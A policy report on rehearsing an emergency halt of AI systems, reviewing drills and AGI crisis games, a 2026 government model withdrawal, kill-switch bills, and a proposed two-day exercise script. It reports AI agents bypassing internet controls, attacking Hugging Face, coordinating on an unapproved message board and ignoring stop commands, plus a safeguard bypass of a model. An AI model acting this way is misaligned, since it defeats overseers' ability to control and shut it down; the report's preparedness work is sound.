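Most research on this question comes from hospitals and the emergency services, which have more real emergencies to study than power grids do. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed studies of how hospitals train staff for mass-casualty incidents. They found 21 that met their criteria, most with serious design weaknesses. Drills helped staff learn procedures and revealed faults in the plans, but the evidence was too weak for firm conclusions about how effective the drills were.

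Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reached a similar result in a broader review of health-emergency exercises. Participants often gained knowledge and confidence, but few studies followed them into a real emergency. Some of the same researchers later surveyed and interviewed health staff who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017. Those who had taken part in exercises beforehand felt better prepared. However, the researchers could not randomly assign staff to exercises, so keener or more experienced people may have been more likely to attend.

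The public inquiry into the same bombing found a failure that had already occurred in an exercise. In May 2016, during a counter-terrorism exercise called Winchester Accord, the police officer in charge of the initial response was overloaded, and the other services struggled to get the information they needed. A year later, the police had not corrected the problem, and the officer in that post was overloaded again during the response to the bombing. Firefighters reached the arena about two hours after the explosion.

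In *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), Donahue and Tuohy drew on after-action reports and the experience of senior emergency responders, and found the same problems in one disaster after another: uncoordinated leadership, failed communications, weak planning, resource shortages and poor public relations. They argue that organizations identify lessons fairly easily but rarely turn them into lasting changes in training and procedure. Agencies often write reports soon after the event and then lose interest, and staff who remember the lesson move to other jobs.

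Donahue and Tuohy's method can show that problems recur, but not how often. Reports and interviews concentrate on what went wrong, and once an agency has properly learned a lesson, there is no failure to report next time. Their list still fits GridEx and Cyber Storm uncomfortably well, though they wrote it five years before the first GridEx.

Audits are a more direct test because they check individual actions. In 2009, GAO found that the federal government was not systematically tracking whether agencies had carried out corrective actions from exercises for its most senior officials. In Britain, the COVID-19 inquiry reported in 2024 that officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus by June 2020. They had paused some of the work because the government moved staff to prepare for a no-deal Brexit.

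We can't tell from these cases what share of GridEx recommendations utilities have carried out. Cygnus and Manchester are famous because the follow-up failed, and inquiries don't investigate disasters that an exercise prevented. Still, the evidence supports the fairly strong conclusion that exercises are good at finding problems, but organizations can't assume that somebody will fix them.

### What an outsider can conclude

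The public reports show which problems participants recognized and which subjects the organizers considered important. Several exercises have raised communications, which suggests that the subject deserves attention. Laws, official plans and new industry programs can provide independent evidence that something has changed.

Confirming that a particular utility corrected its problem would require its improvement plan and proof that the correction worked. A signed form marked "complete" might mean only that the utility bought the phones. Determining whether the industry responds faster than it did two years ago would require timed logs from the same organizations under comparable conditions. These data are mostly private, and in some cases nobody has collected them.

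Even complete records of GridEx VIII, including the restricted ones, would show how players answered injects but not whether damaged equipment would have worked again. To learn that, researchers would need tests on real systems or good records of real attacks.

### Agreed criteria and a second test

Organizers could get much better evidence by agreeing on success criteria before the exercise and repeating the tests that participants fail. For example, a criterion might be that 90 percent of utilities reach their reliability coordinator within 15 minutes of losing their normal telephones. If only 60 percent do so, each utility that failed would correct the fault and repeat the test within six months instead of waiting two years for the next GridEx.

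The second test should present the same difficulty with different details. If players know that the hotline will fail at ten o'clock, they can have the satellite phone ready. But if planners also remove the satellite phones, a worse result won't show whether the original correction worked. Organizers should report results for returning utilities and newcomers separately, because a change in who takes part can also change the result.

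Official plans from 2026 leave room for shared measures. The July guide on isolating utilities calls for tests of all vital systems, CISA promised in October to modernize its exercises, and NERC has already listed improvements for GridEx IX. Including one shared measure in GridEx IX would be a useful start, even if it covered only the time needed to reach a coordinator.

A fixed target would also tempt utilities to prepare for it and neglect everything else, as some Locked Shields teams did when they set up dummy services to fool the scoring system. The E-ISAC could publish the overall pass rate and the number of successful retests without naming the utilities. It would also need to withhold individual results from NERC's enforcement staff, or a utility worried about a penalty might choose the easiest injects.

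## Which AI emergencies have already been rehearsed

GridEx has been running for 15 years, while exercises about AI emergencies began only around 2024 and are much smaller. Officials, army officers and members of Congress have talked through crises involving AI, mostly in sessions of less than a day with a dozen to a few dozen people.

What these exercises can teach about an AI halt depends on what goes wrong in the scenario. If attackers use AI, defenders can't easily stop it, since it may be running in another country, and they will probably want to keep their own AI working. If an AI service fails, through an accident or an attack, its customers have to manage without it, much as they would during a halt. If AI systems act outside their developers' control, the obvious response is to stop them, and somebody has to find out whether that is possible.

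| Exercise | Date | Players | Length | What goes wrong | Stopping systems, in public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's first AI tabletop | 13 June 2024 | Over 50 AI experts | 4 hours | Cyber incident in a system that uses AI | Not mentioned |
| Robot Insurgency | Spring 2025, four runs | 11 to 14 per run | 2 hours each | AI agents spread outside anyone's control | Players wanted shutdowns but doubted the government could carry them out |
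| Societal Warfare | June 2025 to April 2026, seven runs | Former officials, law students, academics, researchers | 2 hours each | China exploits anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | Not mentioned |
| AI TTX 2.0 | 27 April 2026 | 14 industry executives, with military leaders | Half a day | An enemy uses AI for very fast cyberattacks | Not mentioned |
| War game for members of Congress | 21 July 2026 | Members of two House committees | Three moves | China attacks US transport and the AI systems it uses | Not mentioned |

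"Not mentioned" is only weak evidence, because players may have discussed stopping a system without the organizers reporting it.

### When an AI system is the victim

CISA describes its June 2024 tabletop exercise as the federal government's first with private companies on AI security incidents. It took place at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, and simulated a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system.

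Such an incident raises questions that an ordinary server hack doesn't. Engineers can compare a program with a clean copy and read the lines that changed, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. If an attacker has tampered with the training data, the model may work normally apart from a few harmful answers. The company then has to decide what to tell the model's other users and whether to switch the model off while engineers investigate.

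CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the objectives, which mostly concern information sharing and weaknesses in companies' response plans. A second exercise, held in San Francisco that September, tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025, seven months after the first exercise, which is fast by the standards of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The playbook explains what a company should report about an attack on an AI system and what CISA will do with the information. But reporting is voluntary, and the playbook gives CISA no power to make a company switch off a model.

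No published exercise seems to have started with a plain outage, in which a large AI provider goes offline for a week and takes down thousands of customers' services. Quantum Dawn VII came fairly close when it simulated the loss of a cloud service for trading government debt, but that service wasn't AI. The omission matters because a bank that loses its AI provider faces many of the same practical problems whether the cause is a fault or a government order.

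### When people attack with AI

The US Army held an AI tabletop exercise, AI TTX 2.0, at the Pentagon. *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) describes the scenario as a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy's AI launched cyberattacks that changed faster than people could respond. The Army asked executives from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike to come up with AI tools that could defend its networks, many of which include old equipment, and planned to test the results within 30 to 90 days.

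That deadline is a strength, because few exercises in this field commit anyone to a follow-up within three months. An earlier exercise, in 2025, also led to a project to deploy AI tools. But the Army wanted to adopt more AI agents and put the question to companies that sell them. Jamison mentions no discussion of how a soldier would stop a defending agent that began to block the Army's own traffic.

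In the war game for Congress, members played the US government against an AI agent playing China's. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, which shares the agent's name. The game was set in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and hackers preparing to disrupt the ports and railways that the US military would need.

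Both sides placed tokens on ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics software and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

The Americans spread their tokens widely, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. In the second move, it attacked ports again, along with the software and IT companies that connect shippers to the military. In the third, it attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, corrupting the data that people used to make decisions.

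The rules probably explain part of this result, which CSIS presents as a lesson about Chinese strategy. If each side had 20 tokens (an invented number) and the defenders put two on each of ten targets, the attacker could put five on each of four targets and win all four. The defenders would win none of the other six, because a two-token lead isn't big enough. Red Kraken also seems to have moved after the Americans, so it could see where they were weak. A fairly simple program could have beaten a spread-out defence under these conditions.

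CSIS also writes that the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. Nobody can check that without knowing what Beijing would have done, and CSIS uses the article to ask Congress to fund more such games. Using an opponent that adapts is still sensible, because the scripted injects in most exercises can't exploit a gap the players have just left.

The third move came closest to a decision about stopping AI. If the scheduling software can no longer be trusted, somebody has to choose between using it anyway and moving cargo by telephone and spreadsheet. A grid operator who lost confidence in SCADA would face a similar choice. CSIS recommends tested ways to roll a model back to an earlier version and procedures for working by hand, but it doesn't report that the players made this choice. *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), from the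 House Committee on Homeland Security, doesn't report it either. Reporters had to leave before play began so that members could speak freely.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

The largest series of AI crisis games comes from RAND, an American research organization. RAND calls its gaming platform Infinite Potential and uses that name as the main title of each report in the series. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it often means AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

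By late 2025, RAND had run 52 games with nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Girven, who works on the series. At two hours a game, that comes to 13 or 14 players per game. The players usually take the roles of the president's most senior national security advisers. A facilitator presents a crisis, the players discuss what to recommend, the crisis changes, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record what the players were unsure about and which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

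In the Societal Warfare games, China exploited Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and about AI safety, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence quickly enough to act. They thought diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. State and local officials could be the first to respond to the attacks, without clear contact with federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems involved.

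This scenario would complicate an AI halt, because foreign propagandists could demand a shutdown just when officials had a real safety reason to order one. The officials would then have to persuade the public that they weren't giving in to the campaign. RAND's players found that the campaign in their exercise worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies.

Another game in the series, Viral Uplift, concerns AI and biological threats. Its players wanted better disease surveillance and ways to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues 2026, in *Infinite Potential*). In Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion program to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks for government support (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, in *Infinite Potential*). The six groups that played it wanted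 a credible way to check such a claim. A government considering a halt would also need one, because it would first have to know what the company's system could do.

### Robot Insurgency: AI agents that nobody controls

Robot Insurgency is the game most relevant to an AI halt. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it over two months. The game begins after a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without a human in charge. The agents have spread through computer networks around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

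The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop the spread. The government could hardly mobilize against China while working closely with it, so the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

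All four groups also wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected. They doubted that the government could do this on a large scale, and they didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to disconnect them safely. To decide what to disconnect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, such as energy and transport, which is too broad for a president to use in choosing which substations to isolate.

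Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since an agent that controls the software might ignore a command to stop. Others pointed out that many robots come from abroad, so the government would need foreign manufacturers to cooperate. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. Players also disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, because people might wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

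In every run, at least some players also wanted a plan to keep developing AI during the crisis, arguing that the country would need it to defend itself against attacks by AI. This conflicts with a broad halt, because if the president ordered all large AI data centers to power down, the defenders would lose their AI tools too. An order would have to exempt some systems, and somebody would have to make sure that the agents hadn't reached them.

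The agreement among the four groups is weaker evidence than it appears, because the idea of a shutdown may have come from the game. In RAND's summary of the scenario, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems, and the players discussed options that their fictional staff had prepared. The players' doubts about carrying out a shutdown are more informative.

The players were also less senior than their roles suggest. RAND's figures add up to 50 places across the four runs. Current or former government officials filled 17 and analysts filled the other 33. One run had 12 players, of whom one was an official and nine were junior analysts. An analyst may well see the technical problem more clearly than a cabinet secretary, but is less likely to know who would object to a shutdown or which lawyer would have to approve it.

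Players in these games recommended a course of action to an imaginary president, but nobody had to write and issue an order, find the law that allowed it or reach the night manager of a data center. The shutdowns they discussed were mostly of robots, vehicles and infrastructure, not of the AI models themselves.

By the second turn, the agents may have spread too far to be stopped, as many players said. The scenario is a good way to show officials why they should prepare, but a poor test of a halt. A milder scenario, in which the agents were still running only in one company's data centers, would make players decide whether to stop them while they still could. RAND plans to run the scenario again with more carefully developed options, and future players may get ready-made plans to criticize.

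Governments in Europe and Canada have tried similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used RAND's method. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a Canadian research institute, helped to develop the exercises. In Canada, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with people from government, universities and business, according to *AI National Security Scenarios* by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The European and Canadian exercises both involved people who might have to advise on a real crisis, but the published descriptions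 don't show anyone practising an order to stop AI systems.

### What AI companies rehearse

During a halt, AI companies would be in the same position as the utilities, because they run the models and their staff know how to stop them. Much less is public about the companies' exercises than about RAND's.

Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of a 9 October Axios report, says executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

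The planning Axios describes is largely political. The executives expect public anger and an attempt in Congress to shut AI down, and they are concentrating on educating lawmakers before that happens. This could be useful, since a badly drafted law might stop a hospital's software along with the dangerous system, but it could also serve the companies' interest in keeping the law weak. The planning doesn't test whether an engineer can stop a model outside working hours.

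OpenAI told Axios that its "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it doesn't treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compares the planning to continuity exercises at many large companies. OpenAI's wording suggests tabletop exercises, but the statement gives no dates, scenarios or results, so outsiders can't tell whether staff ever switch anything off. AI companies have stopped some of their own systems after real incidents in 2026, and they may have learned more from that than from the discussions.

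Axios reports that a law requiring a kill switch for advanced AI has support in both parties and from some companies, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. People can already download many capable models and run them on their own computers, so a company's exercise could at most show that it can stop the copies it controls.

### The missing operators

Small games require no preparation from players, and they let RAND change the scenario between runs and invite people who would never give up two days for GridEx. The games have already produced a useful list of things nobody seems to know, such as which machines the government could stop and what else would fail if it stopped them.

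RAND recruited officials and policy analysts for Robot Insurgency. Few players were engineers who run data centers, power stations or robot fleets, though these engineers are the people most likely to know the answers. They are more likely to take part in GridEx or Cyber Storm. One hour of play by the 15,000 participants in GridEx VII would have produced over ten times as many player-hours as RAND's first 52 games.

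The large exercises have treated AI mostly as a tool for attackers or defenders, as at Locked Shields, and the planned G7 exercises will do the same. No published scenario for GridEx, Cyber Storm or Quantum Dawn includes an order for operators to stop their own AI systems.

A news search from October 2026 onward found no report of a government exercise that included such an order. Governments may have held one in secret, and a small tabletop exercise could easily go unnoticed.

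The nearest proposal is a "stand-down drill". Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommended it in November, particularly for national security and critical infrastructure. An organization tells its AI agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. The agents have to be working together at the time, because a group may get around a control that stops each agent alone. The drill would produce physical evidence that a tabletop exercise can't, but only for agents the organization already knows it is running.

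## Writing an AI halt into a national exercise

A drill that begins with an agent built on someone else's model raises the question of who can stop the model itself, which the organization running the agent can't answer. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want a "kill switch" for AI haven't made clear who would use it, what it would shut off or when. Planners need at least working answers to all three questions before they can write the first inject.

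### Four levels of halt

The table divides AI halts into four levels. The division is this reference's own.

| Level | Who could order it now | Who carries it out | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pause: one company suspends tool use and training | The company itself | Its engineers | Its research, and products in which the model acts through other software |
| Model withdrawal: one model goes offline for all customers | The company, or the Commerce Department on disputed legal grounds | The developer and every cloud provider that offers the model | Services built on the model, unless they can switch to another |
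| Class suspension: similar models from several developers go offline | Nobody clearly | Several developers and cloud providers | Most advanced AI services and their usual replacements |
| Data center shutdown: named sites power down | The owner; no law exists for this purpose | Site staff, together with the grid operator | Everything in the building, including other customers' ordinary computing |

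A model without tools can still answer questions, but it can't run programs, open websites or change files. Customers can impose a similar limit on their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking credentials the agents need. MuleSoft says the halt works even if an agent tries to evade it, but a utility should test that claim before relying on it.

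Withdrawing a single model may achieve little if the agents can switch to another. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model memory and access to tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can send its requests to a competitor's model when the first disappears. Suspending a whole class of models would remove the obvious replacements, but not the Chinese models he also mentions.

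Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told the same reporters that stopping AI in one building could be "trivially easy", because somebody can cut the power or the network. But a data center that loses outside power would switch to its batteries and generators, so site staff have to do the shutdown themselves. They have to do it in steps agreed with the reliability coordinator, to avoid another jump in frequency like the one in Virginia in July 2026.

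### The model withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has already forced one model withdrawal. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed online, so many customers could use those instead.

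The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), it also complained of a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details. An exercise can test whether officials attach evidence to a request and whether the developer's engineers have time to check it, though it can't settle the dispute over how serious the Fable 5 problem was.

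Stopping the models took hours, but restarting them took almost three weeks. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day, with the cloud platforms to follow. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to an older model.

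The government's conditions were much vaguer than the engineering. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and report malicious activity. None of these commitments is a test that a model could pass or fail on a particular day.

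### What the law allows

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the export rules fit this case. The letter cited a provision on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, yet it covered foreign nationals from every country. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and a person who sends a question to Fable 5 never receives the model. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument.

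Even if the courts accepted the order, export law would be a poor way to halt an AI system. A company that could verify its users' nationality could keep serving Americans, so the model would still be running. Informal pressure may work better in some cases. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

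The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a clearer power. Under the draft of 13 July, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The department would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a serious incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users how the order might affect them and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

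Under the draft, officials are also meant to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. But the draft sets no end date for an order and no conditions for a restart. An emergency order to a utility, by contrast, lapses after 15 days unless the government renews it. The draft would also be awkward to use for suspending a whole class of systems, because it is written for a single company whose system has already caused an incident.

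Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists both bills). That power could cover a developer pause.

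A third bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it in September. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That is a good question for an exercise, because a vague order would leave a hospital unsure whether its software was covered.

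In the White House accord of September 2026, the companies promised to "self-police", as Tom's Hardware puts it, so the decision to stop a system still rests with them. The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents that month, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could carry a warning or a request, but each government would still need its own legal power to stop a system at home.

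### How OpenAI decided to stop

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. The models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, investigated independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

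CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Such signals are easier to recognize afterwards, since a large laboratory probably records many odd events that lead nowhere. Still, even a very fast shutdown procedure would have helped little if nobody had recognized the reason to use it. An exercise should therefore begin with a weak signal, before anyone has asked for a stop.

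OpenAI was still pausing some model work in late August and had delayed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause of all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

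Both pauses show that a developer can stop valuable work without a government order. But OpenAI judged its own evidence each time and bore the losses from stopping. It did bring outsiders into the investigation of the July incident, including the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, while its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2026). That improves the account of what happened, but it doesn't show who could have overruled the managers if they had wanted to continue.

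### A two-day script

The following script was written for this report, and no exercise organizer has adopted it. It would fit GridEx's two days of distributed play or part of Cyber Storm.

The exercise needs to add the on-call engineers of at least two AI developers, operations staff from three cloud providers, and the operator of a large data center. The Commerce Department has to take part alongside CISA. As customers, the planners should recruit utilities, hospitals, banks and a state benefits office that use AI in their daily work, plus several small companies. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes a security executive who expects smaller companies to be at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

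Players receive these starting facts:

- Alder, a fictional developer, sells one advanced model directly and through three cloud providers.
- Agents built on the model handle customer cases, schedule crews and repair software at many of the participating organizations.
- For the exercise, CISA can order any of the four levels of halt. The planners hand out the text of this invented power beforehand.
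- Alder and CISA have agreed on written conditions for a restart.

Exercise control also knows that a reseller runs a copy of the model that is missing from Alder's list.

Every message carries the words EXERCISE ONLY, and players send it only through the exercise's own system. Nobody sends a stop command to a live service.

| Time | To | Message | Decision to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:30 | Alder | EXERCISE ONLY: About 40 agents in a training run are exchanging files through a folder nobody approved. No harm found. | Whether to pause tool use and training, and whether to tell CISA |
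| 09:15 | Two utilities and a hospital | EXERCISE ONLY: An agent built on Alder's model has changed access rules on your network without being asked. | Whether to cut off the agent and warn the ISAC |
| 10:00 | CISA and Alder | EXERCISE ONLY: Three sectors report the same behaviour. Alder can't promise that the agents will obey a stop command. | Who requests a withdrawal, and who signs the order |
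| 11:00 | All operators | EXERCISE ONLY: Alder's model is offline for all customers until further notice. | Whether to switch models, work by hand or close the service |
| 13:00 | Alder and the cloud providers | EXERCISE ONLY: A customer is still getting answers from the model through a reseller. | How to find the missing copy, and who may declare the stop complete |
| 14:30 | CISA, the data center and the reliability coordinator | EXERCISE ONLY: Copies at one site ignore the stop command. The site draws 400 MW. | How to power down in steps and warn the site's other customers |
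| Day 2, 09:00 | CISA, Commerce, developers and cloud providers | EXERCISE ONLY: Agents on a second company's model now behave the same way. | Which class of models to suspend, and whether to exempt cyber defenders |
| 11:00 | Benefits office and CISA | EXERCISE ONLY: 16,800 cases are waiting. The office wants to use an older model. | Whether to grant an exemption, and on what evidence |
| 13:00 | All players | EXERCISE ONLY: The story moves to 72 hours after the withdrawal. Alder has corrected the fault and asks to restart. | Whether the evidence meets the agreed conditions, and who returns first |
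| 15:00 | Alder and a hospital | EXERCISE ONLY: After the restart, an agent has changed a file without permission. | Whether to continue, go back a stage or stop everything |

If the players haven't ordered a withdrawal by 11:00 on the first day, exercise control issues the order itself and records that the players did not. Without an order, the operators would have nothing to respond to.

To simulate the loss of AI without harming customers, each operator gives a few employees copies of 100 closed cases and has them work for an hour without AI, while real service continues in the next room. This measures how fast they work by hand, which a manager might otherwise guess.

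Alder's engineers can also practise a real stop on an isolated group of machines. The cloud providers then check their simulated records for signs that the model is still running, and somebody outside Alder sends it test requests through every known route. The stop counts as confirmed when every request fails, including the one sent through the reseller.

The order of the restart depends on customers' needs and the model's abilities. Engineers first run the corrected model on isolated machines. A few hospitals and utilities then regain access, without tool use, followed by all other customers. Tool use returns next, and training resumes last. If something goes wrong at one stage, the players can return to the previous stage instead of shutting everything down again.

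### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to order | From the first written request until Alder's on-call engineer has the signed order | Players know that a request is coming |
| Share of operators able to list their AI-dependent functions | Complete lists divided by all operators taking part | An operator may hand in a list with gaps |
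| Services held at 4, 24 and 72 hours | Services that still meet the minimum set before play | The 72-hour figure is an estimate, because the story skips two days |
| Time to confirm the stop | From the order until the independent checks find no running copy | Nobody can check a copy that nobody knows about |

Suppose 40 operators take part and 24 hand in a list, but ten of the 24 discover during play that they had missed a function. The share is then 14 out of 40, or 35 percent. Counting lists alone would give 60 percent. Such gaps are likely. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advised clients after the June order, points to AI models inside internal tools, agents and systems that pass requests on automatically. An employee may not know that a scheduling program relies on an AI model.

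Operators should set the minimum level for each service in advance, or they may decide afterwards that whatever they managed was enough. According to MeriTalk, CISA's acting director has told companies to work out a "minimum viability level", so some may have set these minimums for the agency's CI Fortify program.

### How a backlog grows

The benefits office in the script receives 1,000 cases an hour around the clock. With AI it keeps up, but without AI its staff can handle only 300 an hour. (All of these numbers are invented.) After 24 hours:

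Backlog = (1,000 − 300) × 24 = 16,800 cases

When the AI returns, the office can handle 1,200 cases an hour. New ones keep arriving, so only 200 an hour come off the backlog:

Time to clear it = 16,800 ÷ (1,200 − 1,000) = 84 hours

A one-day halt therefore causes another three and a half days of delays. The table applies the same rates to other lengths.

| Length of halt | Cases waiting at restart | Time to clear them |
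|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2,800 | 14 hours |
| 24 hours | 16,800 | 84 hours |
| 72 hours | 50,400 | 252 hours, or ten and a half days |

Spare capacity after the restart matters as much as the length of the halt. If the office could handle only 1,100 cases an hour, the one-day backlog would take 168 hours to clear, and at 1,000 an hour it would never clear. Officials who grant exemptions or restart services in stages should ask for each service's spare capacity, since a service with plenty of it can wait longer.

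The total also doesn't separate urgent cases from routine ones. If staff took cases in order, the longest wait after a one-day halt would be about 17 hours, which is tolerable for someone changing an address but not for someone who needs money for food that evening. If one case in ten were urgent, the office would receive 100 urgent cases an hour, and its staff could handle all of them by hand. But they would need a way to identify those cases, and in many offices the AI may be doing the sorting.

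### Whether it would be worth doing

Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Nguyen thinks that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, and Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that officials would first have to find every copy on phones, laptops and networks. But the agents in the July incident were running in OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI could stop those. A halt may also be useful if it leaves attackers with only weaker models. The planners should include one downloaded copy that keeps running, so that players don't assume the danger is over once a stop at Alder is confirmed.

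Cyber defenders use AI, and the June order took two strong models away from them. CEPA reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the research behind the order, concluded that the controls harmed US cybersecurity. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety at all. Anthropic's own tests complicate both arguments. If several older models could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, but defenders could also have used the older models. Defenders who had Mythos 5 probably lost more, because Anthropic rates it above every other model at finding vulnerabilities. Their probable loss is a good reason to rehearse exemptions for defenders.

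Some players won't believe in agents that escape control. President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and an official who agrees may spend the morning disputing the scenario. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, but players who fear a distant catastrophe may still think one is unlikely this Monday. The planners can avoid most of the argument by offering a version in which the government orders the model withdrawn for legal reasons. That happened in June, and the operators do the same work whatever the cause.

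Companies may also refuse to reveal which of their functions depend on AI. A bank that admits it can't process loans without one AI supplier gives competitors and regulators information they could use against it. The bank could keep its list of these functions private and report only how many it found and how many it kept running. An outside observer could check the list on the bank's premises. The published result would then be a total for the whole sector, which is less useful to the public than results for each bank but much better than banks not taking part.

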